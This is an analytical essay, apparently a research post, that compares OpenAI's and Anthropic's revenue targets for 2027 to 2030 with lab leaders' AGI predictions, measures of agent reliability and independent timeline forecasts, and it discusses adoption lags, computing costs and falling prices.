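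AI is further behind on working with less supervision. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks, according to Help Net Security's report on the announcement. That much intervention would be acceptable in 2027, when a person can still check everything, but it falls well short of the 2030 milestone.

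Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The 2030 milestone would look easy to reach if other businesses made similar progress, but Anthropic's engineers know Claude unusually well. The company also used its own models to judge who was leading the work.

There is less evidence that AI's progress in programming carries over to work that is harder to check. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave two unpublished research questions to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. This was a very small test, and newer models may do better, but it suggests that an agent can carry out every step of a research project and still produce a result that experts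 won't accept. The milestones for law and finance need evidence from real cases and accounts, because METR's tasks come largely from software.

### Where measurement has broken down

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few tasks that long. An 80% horizon of eight hours could also be unreliable, even though it is below that limit, because METR estimates a model's 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve. When a model succeeds at almost every task, only a few long tasks determine the shape of that curve.

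AISI's hardest cybersecurity test also shows only whether a model has passed a certain level, not how far beyond that level it is. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed all 12 attempts, while GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, according to a news item that appears alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026).

The 2030 milestone will be even harder to measure, since it depends on the difference between 90% and 95% reliability. On 100 tasks, that difference is five failures, and a few badly written or wrongly marked tasks could hide it. Testers would also have to find out how long skilled people take on each task, which is expensive when each one takes several days.

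Labs can measure how well agents perform long tasks inside their own companies, but outsiders can't easily check the results. Customers' spending is a useful independent signal. If firms keep paying more for agents while hiring fewer people to check their work, the agents are probably becoming more reliable, whatever the benchmarks show.

### Would today's AI be enough?

The labs could also earn far more without better models if many more firms made full use of the existing ones. At $200 a month, each user has to hand over only about three hours of work a week to AI. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. For a company with 50,000 employees, that could be as little as $2 per employee a year. If it bought $200 monthly subscriptions for half of its staff, it would pay $60 million a year.

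This argument is strong for 2027 and fairly strong for 2028, when the two labs would need only 1.8 and 2.6 times their late-2026 business revenue. It also fits most of OpenAI's consumer forecast. It is much weaker for 2030, because the price of today's AI will fall. If competition cut the price of a given level of capability by 30% a year, AI that costs $200 a month in 2026 would cost about $48 in 2030. The labs would then need about 1.3 billion business users to earn $726 billion. If prices halved every year, the same AI would cost $12.50, and the labs would need 4.8 billion users, more than the world's workforce. Users could hand over more work as AI became cheaper, but the cost of supervising it would limit how much.

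Recent quarters also suggest that a lab's sales depend on how its models compare with its rivals'. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users disliking several Claude models while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's growth then stalled after GPT-6.2's poor reception, and at least one early tester preferred Claude Opus 5.5 for coding. GPT-6.2 was at least as capable as models that had sold well a year earlier, but customers had better alternatives by then. Forlini reports that Google's new Neon model was gaining users, and Amazon had just released an open model.

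A lab that stopped improving its models would probably lose customers and pricing power long before 2030. OpenAI could still earn a large part of its $350 billion from advertising if people kept using ChatGPT. Anthropic would find it much harder to reach $685 billion, because it would have to persuade hundreds of millions of professionals to keep paying for work that cheaper models could do just as well.

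## Do the targets fit what lab leaders say about AGI?

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic predict AI so capable, and so soon, that their companies' 2030 revenue targets can look too small. Most doubts about the targets, by contrast, are about whether AI will be good enough to meet them.

### What the leaders have predicted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, usually talks about "a country of geniuses in a data center". In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read him Anthropic's definition, which describes AI with intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" that can use the software that digital workers use and interact with the physical world. Anthropic had predicted such systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei gave 90% odds that they would exist within ten years, and roughly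 even odds that they would arrive in one or two years, perhaps three. He said nobody had them yet.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At a conference in December 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected "and it will matter much less", the journalist Alex Heath reported. Altman expected a long period of progress between AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at practically everything.

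By February 2026, Altman was saying that the first versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. Salkunrakentaja's Finnish report *Sam Altman ennustaa superälyä vuoteen 2028 mennessä* (2026) notes that he said he could be wrong.

OpenAI also has a narrower goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This would go beyond the "research intern" it announced in September 2026, which works under human direction. An automated AI researcher wouldn't have to be good at law or accounting, so OpenAI could meet this goal without reaching AGI as its charter defines it.

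The table sets these statements beside the closest revenue figures. OpenAI's 2028 figure is the earlier estimate, not a company target.

| Date | Who | Prediction | Revenue figure for the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Altman | "Very surprised" if no AI by 2030 does things people cannot | OpenAI: $350 billion in 2030 |
| February 2026 | Amodei | Even odds of a country of geniuses within one to three years | Anthropic: $190–200 billion in 2028 |
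| February 2026 | Amodei | Trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030 | Goldman, for Anthropic: $442 billion in 2029 |
| February 2026 | Altman | Most of the world's intellectual capacity in data centres by the end of 2028 | OpenAI: about $157 billion in 2028 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI: about $157 billion in 2028 |
| December 2026 | Altman | AI progress keeps accelerating through 2027 | OpenAI: $105 billion in 2027 |

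Altman's 2025 statement comes from Fortune (2025), and his latest one from Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

### The charge of inconsistency

If Amodei's "country of geniuses" arrives in 2027 or 2028, it could by definition do nearly all knowledge work, which Anthropic values at more than $40 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is about 0.5% of that. Employers would have an enormous incentive to buy much more, so either the AI will arrive later than Amodei expects or the target is far too low.

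Even if AI is priced low, at a capture rate of 0.1, Anthropic's target is only 5% of what AI companies would earn by doing all the world's knowledge work. In January 2026, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported Amodei's prediction that each AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. If Anthropic had one such cluster in 2028 and met its target, each genius would earn the company about $3,900 a year.

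The planned growth rates are also hard to reconcile with the predictions. Amodei told Patel that a country of geniuses might make revenue grow three- to tenfold a year, even from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic needs less than twofold growth a year to reach its 2028 target. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027, but going from $105 billion that year to $350 billion in 2030 requires growth of only 49% a year. Its growth would therefore slow sharply just as it hoped to have an automated researcher. In OpenAI's February 2026 breakdown, advertising was the largest single source of new revenue by 2030.

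Patel told Amodei that Anthropic's cautious spending on computing made sense for a company with "more moderate timelines", but not for one that expected Nobel-level AI within a few years. He suggested that Amodei's views were compatible with trillions of dollars of value being ten years away. Amodei disagreed. In the slowest scenario he considered plausible, the country of geniuses would arrive in 2028, with revenue in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue would reach the trillions two years later.

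Anthropic's 2028 target, which Reuters reported six months later, fits that slow scenario well. Together with OpenAI's estimated $157 billion, it comes to about $350 billion. But Anthropic's target contradicts the faster outcomes that Amodei considers at least as likely.

### Slow adoption

Amodei's main reply is that businesses will adopt AI faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer at a large company could start using it as easily as one at a start-up, but large companies adopt it many months later. Their lawyers and security teams have to approve it, executives have to justify the cost, and someone has to plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

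This is good evidence that adoption takes time. Both kinds of company can buy the same product, so a difference in capability can't explain the delay. But a delay of many months for a programming tool is much shorter than the delay needed to reconcile a country of geniuses with the 2030 figures, as the calculation below shows.

Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when a model can't do the job. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI could read a company's files in minutes, share what it learned with every copy of itself, and come already vetted. If it were as capable as a person, it should be easier to take on than a new employee. Yet employers still pay people around $50 trillion a year.

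His own explanation is that models can't learn on the job. He had tried them on simple text tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, and rated the results about seven out of ten. A human editor would improve over six months of feedback, but the models didn't, so he still hired people. Amodei answered that a model can already take in the equivalent of days or weeks of human learning by reading up to a million tokens at once. He thought existing methods would be enough to produce trillions of dollars in revenue, and that there was a good chance of solving longer-term learning within a year or two.

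If Patel is right, much of what looks like slow adoption is a missing capability, and the AGI timeline needs revising. If the problem is slow adoption, firms that have already reorganized their work around AI will hand most of it over while others lag behind, but if AI lacks a capability, even the most enthusiastic firms will keep hiring people for the same jobs. Programming so far looks more like slow adoption, but Patel pointed out that a codebase is unusual because it holds in writing much of what a new employee would have to learn.

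Altman now accepts that adoption is slow. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to Thubron in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*. In August he said he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt software companies soon after its release in 2023. He blamed the economy's "inertia", saying that people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way, as Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* reports. Slow adoption makes OpenAI's modest revenue path easier to reconcile with his forecasts of superintelligence. But GPT-4 was much weaker than today's models, so its limited capability may explain his early mistake just as well.

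### How long would adoption have to take?

The revenue figures imply a particular diffusion lag, which is the time between AI being able to do a job and firms using it widely for that job. Here the lag runs from the arrival of a "country of geniuses" to when customers hand half of all knowledge work to AI.

The calculation starts from the two labs' $128 billion of work-related revenue in late 2026 and the $935 billion in the 2030 example. It assumes that other companies earn 40% of what customers pay for AI's work, that knowledge work stays at $40 trillion, and that adoption follows an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, the ratio of work done by AI to work done by people grows by the same factor each year, which here is between 1.8 and 2.

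| Capture rate | AI's share of knowledge work, late 2026 | AI's share, 2030 | Date when AI does half | Lag if the geniuses arrive in mid-2027 | Lag if they arrive in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 39% | Early 2031 | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 13% | Late 2033 | 6.3 years | 5.3 years |

A lag of roughly three to six years would therefore reconcile the timeline with the revenue figures. That would be much shorter than the lags for steam, electricity or computing, but fairly close to what Amodei has said. He expected trillions in revenue one or two years after the geniuses arrived, and allowed that it could take five, although he doubted it would.

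At either capture rate, customers' spending on AI's work would pass $2 trillion a year around the start of 2031. Amodei found it hard to see how revenue could fail to reach the trillions before 2030, so on this measure the revenue figures imply a date only about a year or two later than his. The gap is small partly because Goldman's forecast for Anthropic is so high. OpenAI's own target would fit a much longer lag.

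### Why Amodei doesn't buy more computing capacity

Anthropic doesn't buy as many data centres as it can get, though a lab that expects a country of geniuses should want to. Amodei's reason, he told Patel, is that data centres take a year or two to build, so the company must decide how much capacity to reserve long before it knows its future revenue.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore commit to $1 trillion of computing a year from late 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. But if its revenue were only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save it from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold a year, or reaching the expected revenue a year late, would also bankrupt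 it. Fortune (2026) reported this risk as the reason for Anthropic's more cautious spending.

The first year of that extrapolation has nearly come true. If Anthropic's run rate kept rising as it did in October, it would reach about $101 billion by the end of 2026. But the company's third-quarter growth of 47% is equivalent to growing about 4.7-fold a year. At that pace the run rate would be about $470 billion at the end of 2027, less than half of the $1 trillion computing bill. A company that had bought computing in the expectation of tenfold growth would be ruined, even though it had grown faster than almost any large company in history.

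Patel replied that he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run a country of geniuses, because they could found their own companies if existing ones didn't want them. Amodei answered that the world couldn't produce that much computing by then, that the benefits of extra research spending diminish, and that the geniuses might arrive a year late. His answer holds up even for someone very confident that powerful AI will arrive soon, because a 90% chance of enormous profit may not be worth a 10% chance of losing the company, especially for people who think their company's survival is important.

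This caution also limits revenue. In Amodei's simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing and uses half of it to serve customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, Anthropic would need about $130 billion of computing to earn $195 billion in 2028. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over five years, they would support about $240 billion of revenue a year. The 2028 target may therefore reflect how much computing Anthropic has been willing to buy more than how much AI its customers would want.

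But a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why the geniuses would be so cheap. If demand far exceeded supply, Anthropic could raise its prices. At $100,000 a year each, $195 billion would pay for fewer than two million geniuses, not 50 million. The shortage could reconcile the timeline with the target only if Anthropic ran far fewer geniuses than Amodei has suggested, or kept most of them for its own research.

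Computing also looks less scarce across the industry. Amodei estimated that AI companies would have about 100 gigawatts of capacity in 2028, each costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year, or $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year in total. At the ratio of revenue to computing costs in his example, that would support $1.5 trillion to $2.3 trillion of revenue, about four to six times the total estimated earlier for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division. His estimate was mental arithmetic, and companies such as Google and Meta will use much of this capacity for their own products. Even so, if the industry builds that much, a shortage of computing won't limit its revenue to a few hundred billion dollars.

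### Falling prices

In principle, cheap enough AI could remove the inconsistency. If AI did all $40 trillion of knowledge work for 1% of what people would have earned, its sellers would take in only $400 billion, about what the three companies would earn in 2028 on the earlier estimates.

The sellers probably couldn't afford such low prices by then. On Amodei's figures, using half of the industry's computing to serve customers would cost $500 billion to $750 billion a year, more than the $400 billion those customers would pay. Anthropic has also told investors to expect profits from 2028, as Patel pointed out.

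Falling prices are a more convincing explanation when combined with slow adoption. If customers gave AI a fifth of knowledge work and paid 5% of what people would have earned for it, revenue would again be $400 billion. Neither assumption is extreme for an AI that has existed for only a year. But customers would get $8 trillion worth of work, and the economic change would be far larger than one would guess from the labs' revenue.

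### Targets below expectations

Labs may also give investors figures that their leaders privately expect to beat. Anthropic's record supports this, since its 2026 revenue is on course to be about 3.5 times what it forecast in late 2025. In February 2026, Patel suggested that Anthropic might be spending $100 billion a year on computing by 2027 or 2028, in a market worth $200 billion. Amodei declined to give exact figures but said "these numbers are too small".

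If Anthropic beat its 2028 target by the same factor of 3.5, it would earn about $680 billion. At a capture rate of 0.1, its models would be doing 17% of the world's knowledge work instead of 5%. That closes much of the gap, but 17% is still far from nearly all knowledge work.

Altman, too, has been more optimistic in public than OpenAI's plans were. When an interviewer suggested in October 2025 that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about '27?" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). OpenAI didn't forecast that much revenue for 2027 until December 2026. But the company's forecasts don't look reliably cautious, since it cut those for agents and its run rate in November 2026 was disappointing.

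### A deliberate slowdown

Amodei's timeline now depends partly on whether governments and labs follow his advice. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He called on the industry to slow down, and argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. He also disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

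The slowdown Amodei called for probably isn't the reason for Anthropic's 2028 revenue target, because Anthropic already had that target in August, before his call. But a delay of a year or two could move the country of geniuses from 2027 to 2028 or 2029. Most of Anthropic's 2028 revenue would then come from less capable AI, and the target would no longer look strange.

The proposed speed limits are also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has told investors. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI, and that it rules out slowing down alone. The two positions are compatible if every lab has to obey the same limits, but otherwise Anthropic would have to choose between them. Altman, meanwhile, is predicting another year of acceleration.

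### When AGI meant $100 billion in profit

OpenAI and Microsoft once gave AGI a financial definition. Their partnership limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology after OpenAI reached AGI, so they needed a way to decide when that had happened. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit.

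OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if the panel confirmed the claim. The new terms valued Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to SlashGear's *Sam Altman Is Getting Bold With His Predictions For OpenAI's Future Profits*.

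The old profit threshold made some sense in a contract, because accountants can measure profit and there is no agreed test for AGI. But profit is a worse measure of capability than revenue. Both depend on prices, adoption and market share, and profit also depends on costs and how much a company chooses to invest. Alphabet made about $201 billion in profit in the first nine months of 2026, twice the threshold, largely from businesses that don't need AGI.

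In Amodei's simplified example, a less profitable year can lead to a more capable model. A lab spends $100 billion on computing. If demand matches the forecast, the lab has $150 billion in revenue and makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is half as high, revenue is $75 billion and the lab loses $25 billion. But it then needs only $25 billion of computing to serve customers, which leaves $75 billion for research instead of $50 billion, so its next model may be better.

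OpenAI expects to spend more cash than it earns through 2030. If Altman is right about superintelligence, the company could have it by 2028 and still be years away from its first $100 billion in profit.

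## Which independent AI forecasts do the targets match?

Forecasters outside the labs disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will match people at most work. Their dates range from 2027 or 2028, close to Amodei's, to around 2050. Revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 is compatible with even the late forecasts, and is much less than the early ones imply.

### Turning revenue into a date

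The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is unusual in using revenue to forecast capability. Its milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is narrower than AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added revenue to the group's existing method, which used METR's time horizons, and introduced another method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

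The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Before the forecast, the leading lab's annualized revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters put the best AI at 161 points, gaining 15 a year, so the past pattern implied tenfold revenue growth each year. Anthropic's revenue had grown that fast for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow soon and assumed five- to sevenfold a year instead. They then guessed how much the leading lab would be earning when the automated coder arrived, and calculated when revenue would reach that level.

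Their full model lets the pace change as labs add computing power and AI speeds up research. With constant growth the calculation is simple:

**t = log(R₁ / R₀) / log(g)**

Here R₀ is the run rate today, R₁ is the run rate when the automated coder arrives, g is the factor by which revenue grows each year, and t is the number of years from R₀ to R₁. The table starts from Anthropic's reported run rate of $65 billion at the end of July 2026. The three values of R₁ are invented. The last column uses the 92% annual growth that Anthropic needs to meet its 2028 target.

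| Run rate when the automated coder arrives | Sevenfold growth | Fivefold growth | 92% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | May 2027 | July 2027 | December 2028 |
| $1 trillion | December 2027 | April 2028 | October 2030 |
| $3 trillion | July 2028 | December 2028 | Mid-2032 |

When revenue grows this fast, raising the guess for R₁ tenfold delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by only 14 to 17 months. The growth rate matters more. With the slower growth implied by Anthropic's own target, revenue wouldn't reach a $1 trillion threshold until late 2030. But if revenue grew slowly because prices were falling, the automated coder could arrive while the leading lab was still earning far less than $1 trillion.

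The forecasters gave most weight to the programmer speed-up because they found it easier to estimate than the revenue an automated coder would bring. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after October 2070. All three methods produced similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and the agreement is weak evidence because R₁ is a guess.

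Anthropic's revenue has since grown more slowly than the assumed five- to sevenfold a year. At that pace, its run rate would have risen from $65 billion to between $97 billion and $106 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion.

The group's forecasts moved earlier anyway. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

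They did not list revenue among their methods in November. Their main evidence was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. As recently as August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of as much AI-driven acceleration as they inferred from the report.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such forecasts rely too heavily on tidy benchmark tasks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from benchmarks, but it doesn't directly contradict METR's report, because METR was studying Anthropic and Naam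 uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

### The revenue path in AI 2027

"AI 2027", a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in April 2025, describes a fictional leading lab called OpenBrain that automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which co-wrote parts of the scenario, examined whether a real lab could afford this and concluded that OpenAI could reasonably reach $100 billion in annual recurring revenue by mid-2027.

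The leading lab is likely to reach $100 billion earlier than predicted. Anthropic's run rate is on course to pass that level around the end of 2026, about 21 months after the scenario's publication instead of the predicted 27. But FutureSearch expected agents to drive growth much more than sales of model access, while Anthropic earns most of its money by charging for usage.

AI capability progressed more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario predicted, but revenue caught up. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the same grading put lab revenue at 80% of the prediction, but AI's speed-up of AI research at only 17%. One of the forecasters later replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By August, the group put overall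 progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

OpenAI's $105 billion revenue target for 2027 is almost the same as FutureSearch's figure for the mid-year run rate. The two are comparable because a company growing steadily through the year has a mid-year run rate close to its full-year revenue. Goldman forecasts more for Anthropic in 2027, $136 billion. FutureSearch's figure was part of a scenario about superintelligence, but revenue on this scale is now part of ordinary business planning, and OpenAI and Anthropic could reach these amounts without the rest of the scenario coming true.

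### Epoch's growth curves

Epoch AI fitted constant growth rates to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue since each first passed $1 billion a year, and got 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. With tenfold growth, Anthropic would go from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $900 billion at the end of 2027, more than Goldman expects in 2030. These trend lines fit loosely, however. Epoch estimated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion each, with a range from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic probably drew level around the end of March 2026, at less than $30 billion.

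The two labs' combined revenue is a better guide, because it doesn't change when customers switch from one to the other. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If it kept tripling every year, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. The paper calls this extrapolation very naive and concludes only that within six years either revenue growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

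They used the OpenAI figure that still included Microsoft's sales. If we instead use about $35 billion for OpenAI at the end of July, a rough estimate from later reports, the combined run rate was $100 billion. By the end of October it was about $131 billion, so it was still growing almost threefold a year.

The targets imply that this growth will soon slow. You and Bye describe how one would normally expect growth to fall as companies mature, from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and then to the 20–30% of today's technology giants. If each step lasted one year, starting from the roughly $89 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic should book in 2026, their combined revenue would be $267 billion in 2027, $534 billion in 2028, $801 billion in 2029 and $961 billion to $1,041 billion in 2030. OpenAI's target and Goldman's forecast add up to $1,035 billion, which is within that range.

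A combined trillion dollars therefore requires one more year of threefold growth followed by a normal slowdown. If growth instead slowed to twofold in 2027, 50% in 2028, and 25% in both 2029 and 2030, the labs would earn only about $417 billion in 2030.

You and Bye think future revenue growth depends on whether growth comes from improvements in AI or from the spread of existing AI to more users. Use of coding agents surged after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as use of chatbots had after ChatGPT. Revenue can keep growing quickly for as long as AI improves if every such advance opens a new market. But if AI won't open another market as big as coding soon, growth will slow as programmers finish adopting coding agents.

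### The later forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive. In late July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To qualify, one system must pass a set of tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a difficult video game. The median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. This system must also pass a much harder conversation test and assemble a complicated model car, so the date depends partly on robotics.

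Neither question mentions revenue. A separate Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025), puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at 82.5%. But only two people had made predictions, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters in general expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so slow progress in a single occupation could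 delay that date by decades.

| Forecast | Milestone | Method | Latest median | Implication for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Extrapolates AI's effect on AI research | 2027 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Combines time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue | November 2027, January 2029 or January 2030, depending on the forecaster | Leading lab grows five- to sevenfold a year at first |
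| You and Bye, August 2026 | None | Extrapolates combined lab revenue | No date for AGI | Size of the world economy in six years if growth stays at threefold |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Combines volunteers' predictions | October 2032 | None in this question |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Surveys experts | 2050, if before 2100 | None in this question |

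### Who would be surprised?

Forecasters who expect fast AI progress should be surprised if Anthropic only just meets its revenue targets. At the growth rates the AI Futures Project assumed in August, Anthropic's run rate would pass $195 billion in spring 2027 and $685 billion around the end of that year. Anthropic's target is to reach $195 billion in 2028, and Goldman expects it to reach $685 billion in 2030. If a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2027, such slow growth would be hard to explain unless governments restricted its use, labs kept it for their own research, or competition made its work very cheap.

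Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can still find the targets plausible, because partial automation can bring in a great deal of money. Suppose that in 2030 AI can do only a quarter of the world's $40 trillion of knowledge work, and customers give it 60% of that work. At a capture rate of 0.3, AI vendors would earn $1.8 trillion. If OpenAI and Anthropic took 60% of the market, they would earn $1.08 trillion, more than the $935 billion of work-related revenue in the earlier example. This AI would still fall far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, because it couldn't do three-quarters of knowledge work.

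You and Bye reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that if the labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if its capabilities stop improving that month, because firms will still be learning to use the AI that already exists.

The case for high revenue despite late AGI is weakest on price. At a capture rate of 0.1, the two labs in the example would earn only $360 billion. A forecaster who expects both slow progress and very cheap AI should therefore expect combined revenue below $1 trillion in 2030.

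Meeting the targets would still be some evidence for earlier AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2032. The forecaster also thinks the labs have a 70% chance of meeting their 2030 figures if AGI arrives before 2032, and a 35% chance if it doesn't. If the labs succeed and bring in a trillion dollars of revenue, the forecaster's probability of AGI before 2032 rises modestly, from 40% to 57%.

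Revenue at the end of 2027 should distinguish fast forecasts from slow ones much better than revenue in 2030 will. If Anthropic's run rate grew five- to sevenfold a year from July 2026, it would reach $635 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Goldman's forecasts for 2027 and 2029 imply a little under $200 billion.

### Revenue as an indicator of progress

Revenue has a big advantage over benchmarks because customers pay with their own money. A lab can train a model on tasks that resemble a test, and researchers can misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is much harder to persuade thousands of companies to keep paying for something useless. By August 2026, customers were spending almost $10 billion a month on Claude and OpenAI's models.

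But revenue only reflects models that are on sale. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration drew partly on unreleased models. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model failed to meet safety standards. If labs hold back their best models, for safety or to speed up their own research, revenue growth could slow just as capability starts to rise rapidly.

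A single lab's revenue also depends heavily on its rivals. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell to about a third of its previous rate in the third quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) gives several reasons: large customers such as Meta and Microsoft were steering staff towards in-house tools, companies were capping what their engineers could spend on AI, and daily use of OpenAI's coding tool Codex had risen tenfold since early August. None of these reasons implies that Claude had become less capable. From the end of July to the end of October, Anthropic's run rate grew by 25% and OpenAI's by roughly 40%. The AI Futures Project uses only the leading lab's revenue, so a change in market share can look like a change in AI progress under its method.

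Revenue growth also understates progress when prices fall. If revenue triples in a year while the price of the same work halves, customers are buying six times as much work.

Even the basic figures can be wrong. Epoch AI warns that no single number in its database of company revenue is completely reliable. Shares in Nvidia and other AI companies fell when reports corrected OpenAI's September run rate from $70 billion to about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. A comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still gave OpenAI about $70 billion in late November. Investors underestimated Anthropic. In October they cut their year-end forecasts for the company to about $74 billion, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports, and its run rate passed that level the same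 month.

In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the forecasters suggested a more specific signal: whether AI coding revenue looks likely to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. That might never happen, even if AI did all their work. At a capture rate of 0.3, vendors would earn only 30% of the engineers' old wages, so they would have to sell a lot of additional software to exceed those wages.

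Revenue also helps cause the progress it measures. Labs spend it on computing to train better models, which they then sell for more revenue. FutureSearch estimated OpenAI's future revenue to see whether a lab could pay for the research described in AI 2027. A year of high revenue is therefore a reason to expect more capable AI, both because customers have found the current models useful and because the labs have more money to build the next ones.

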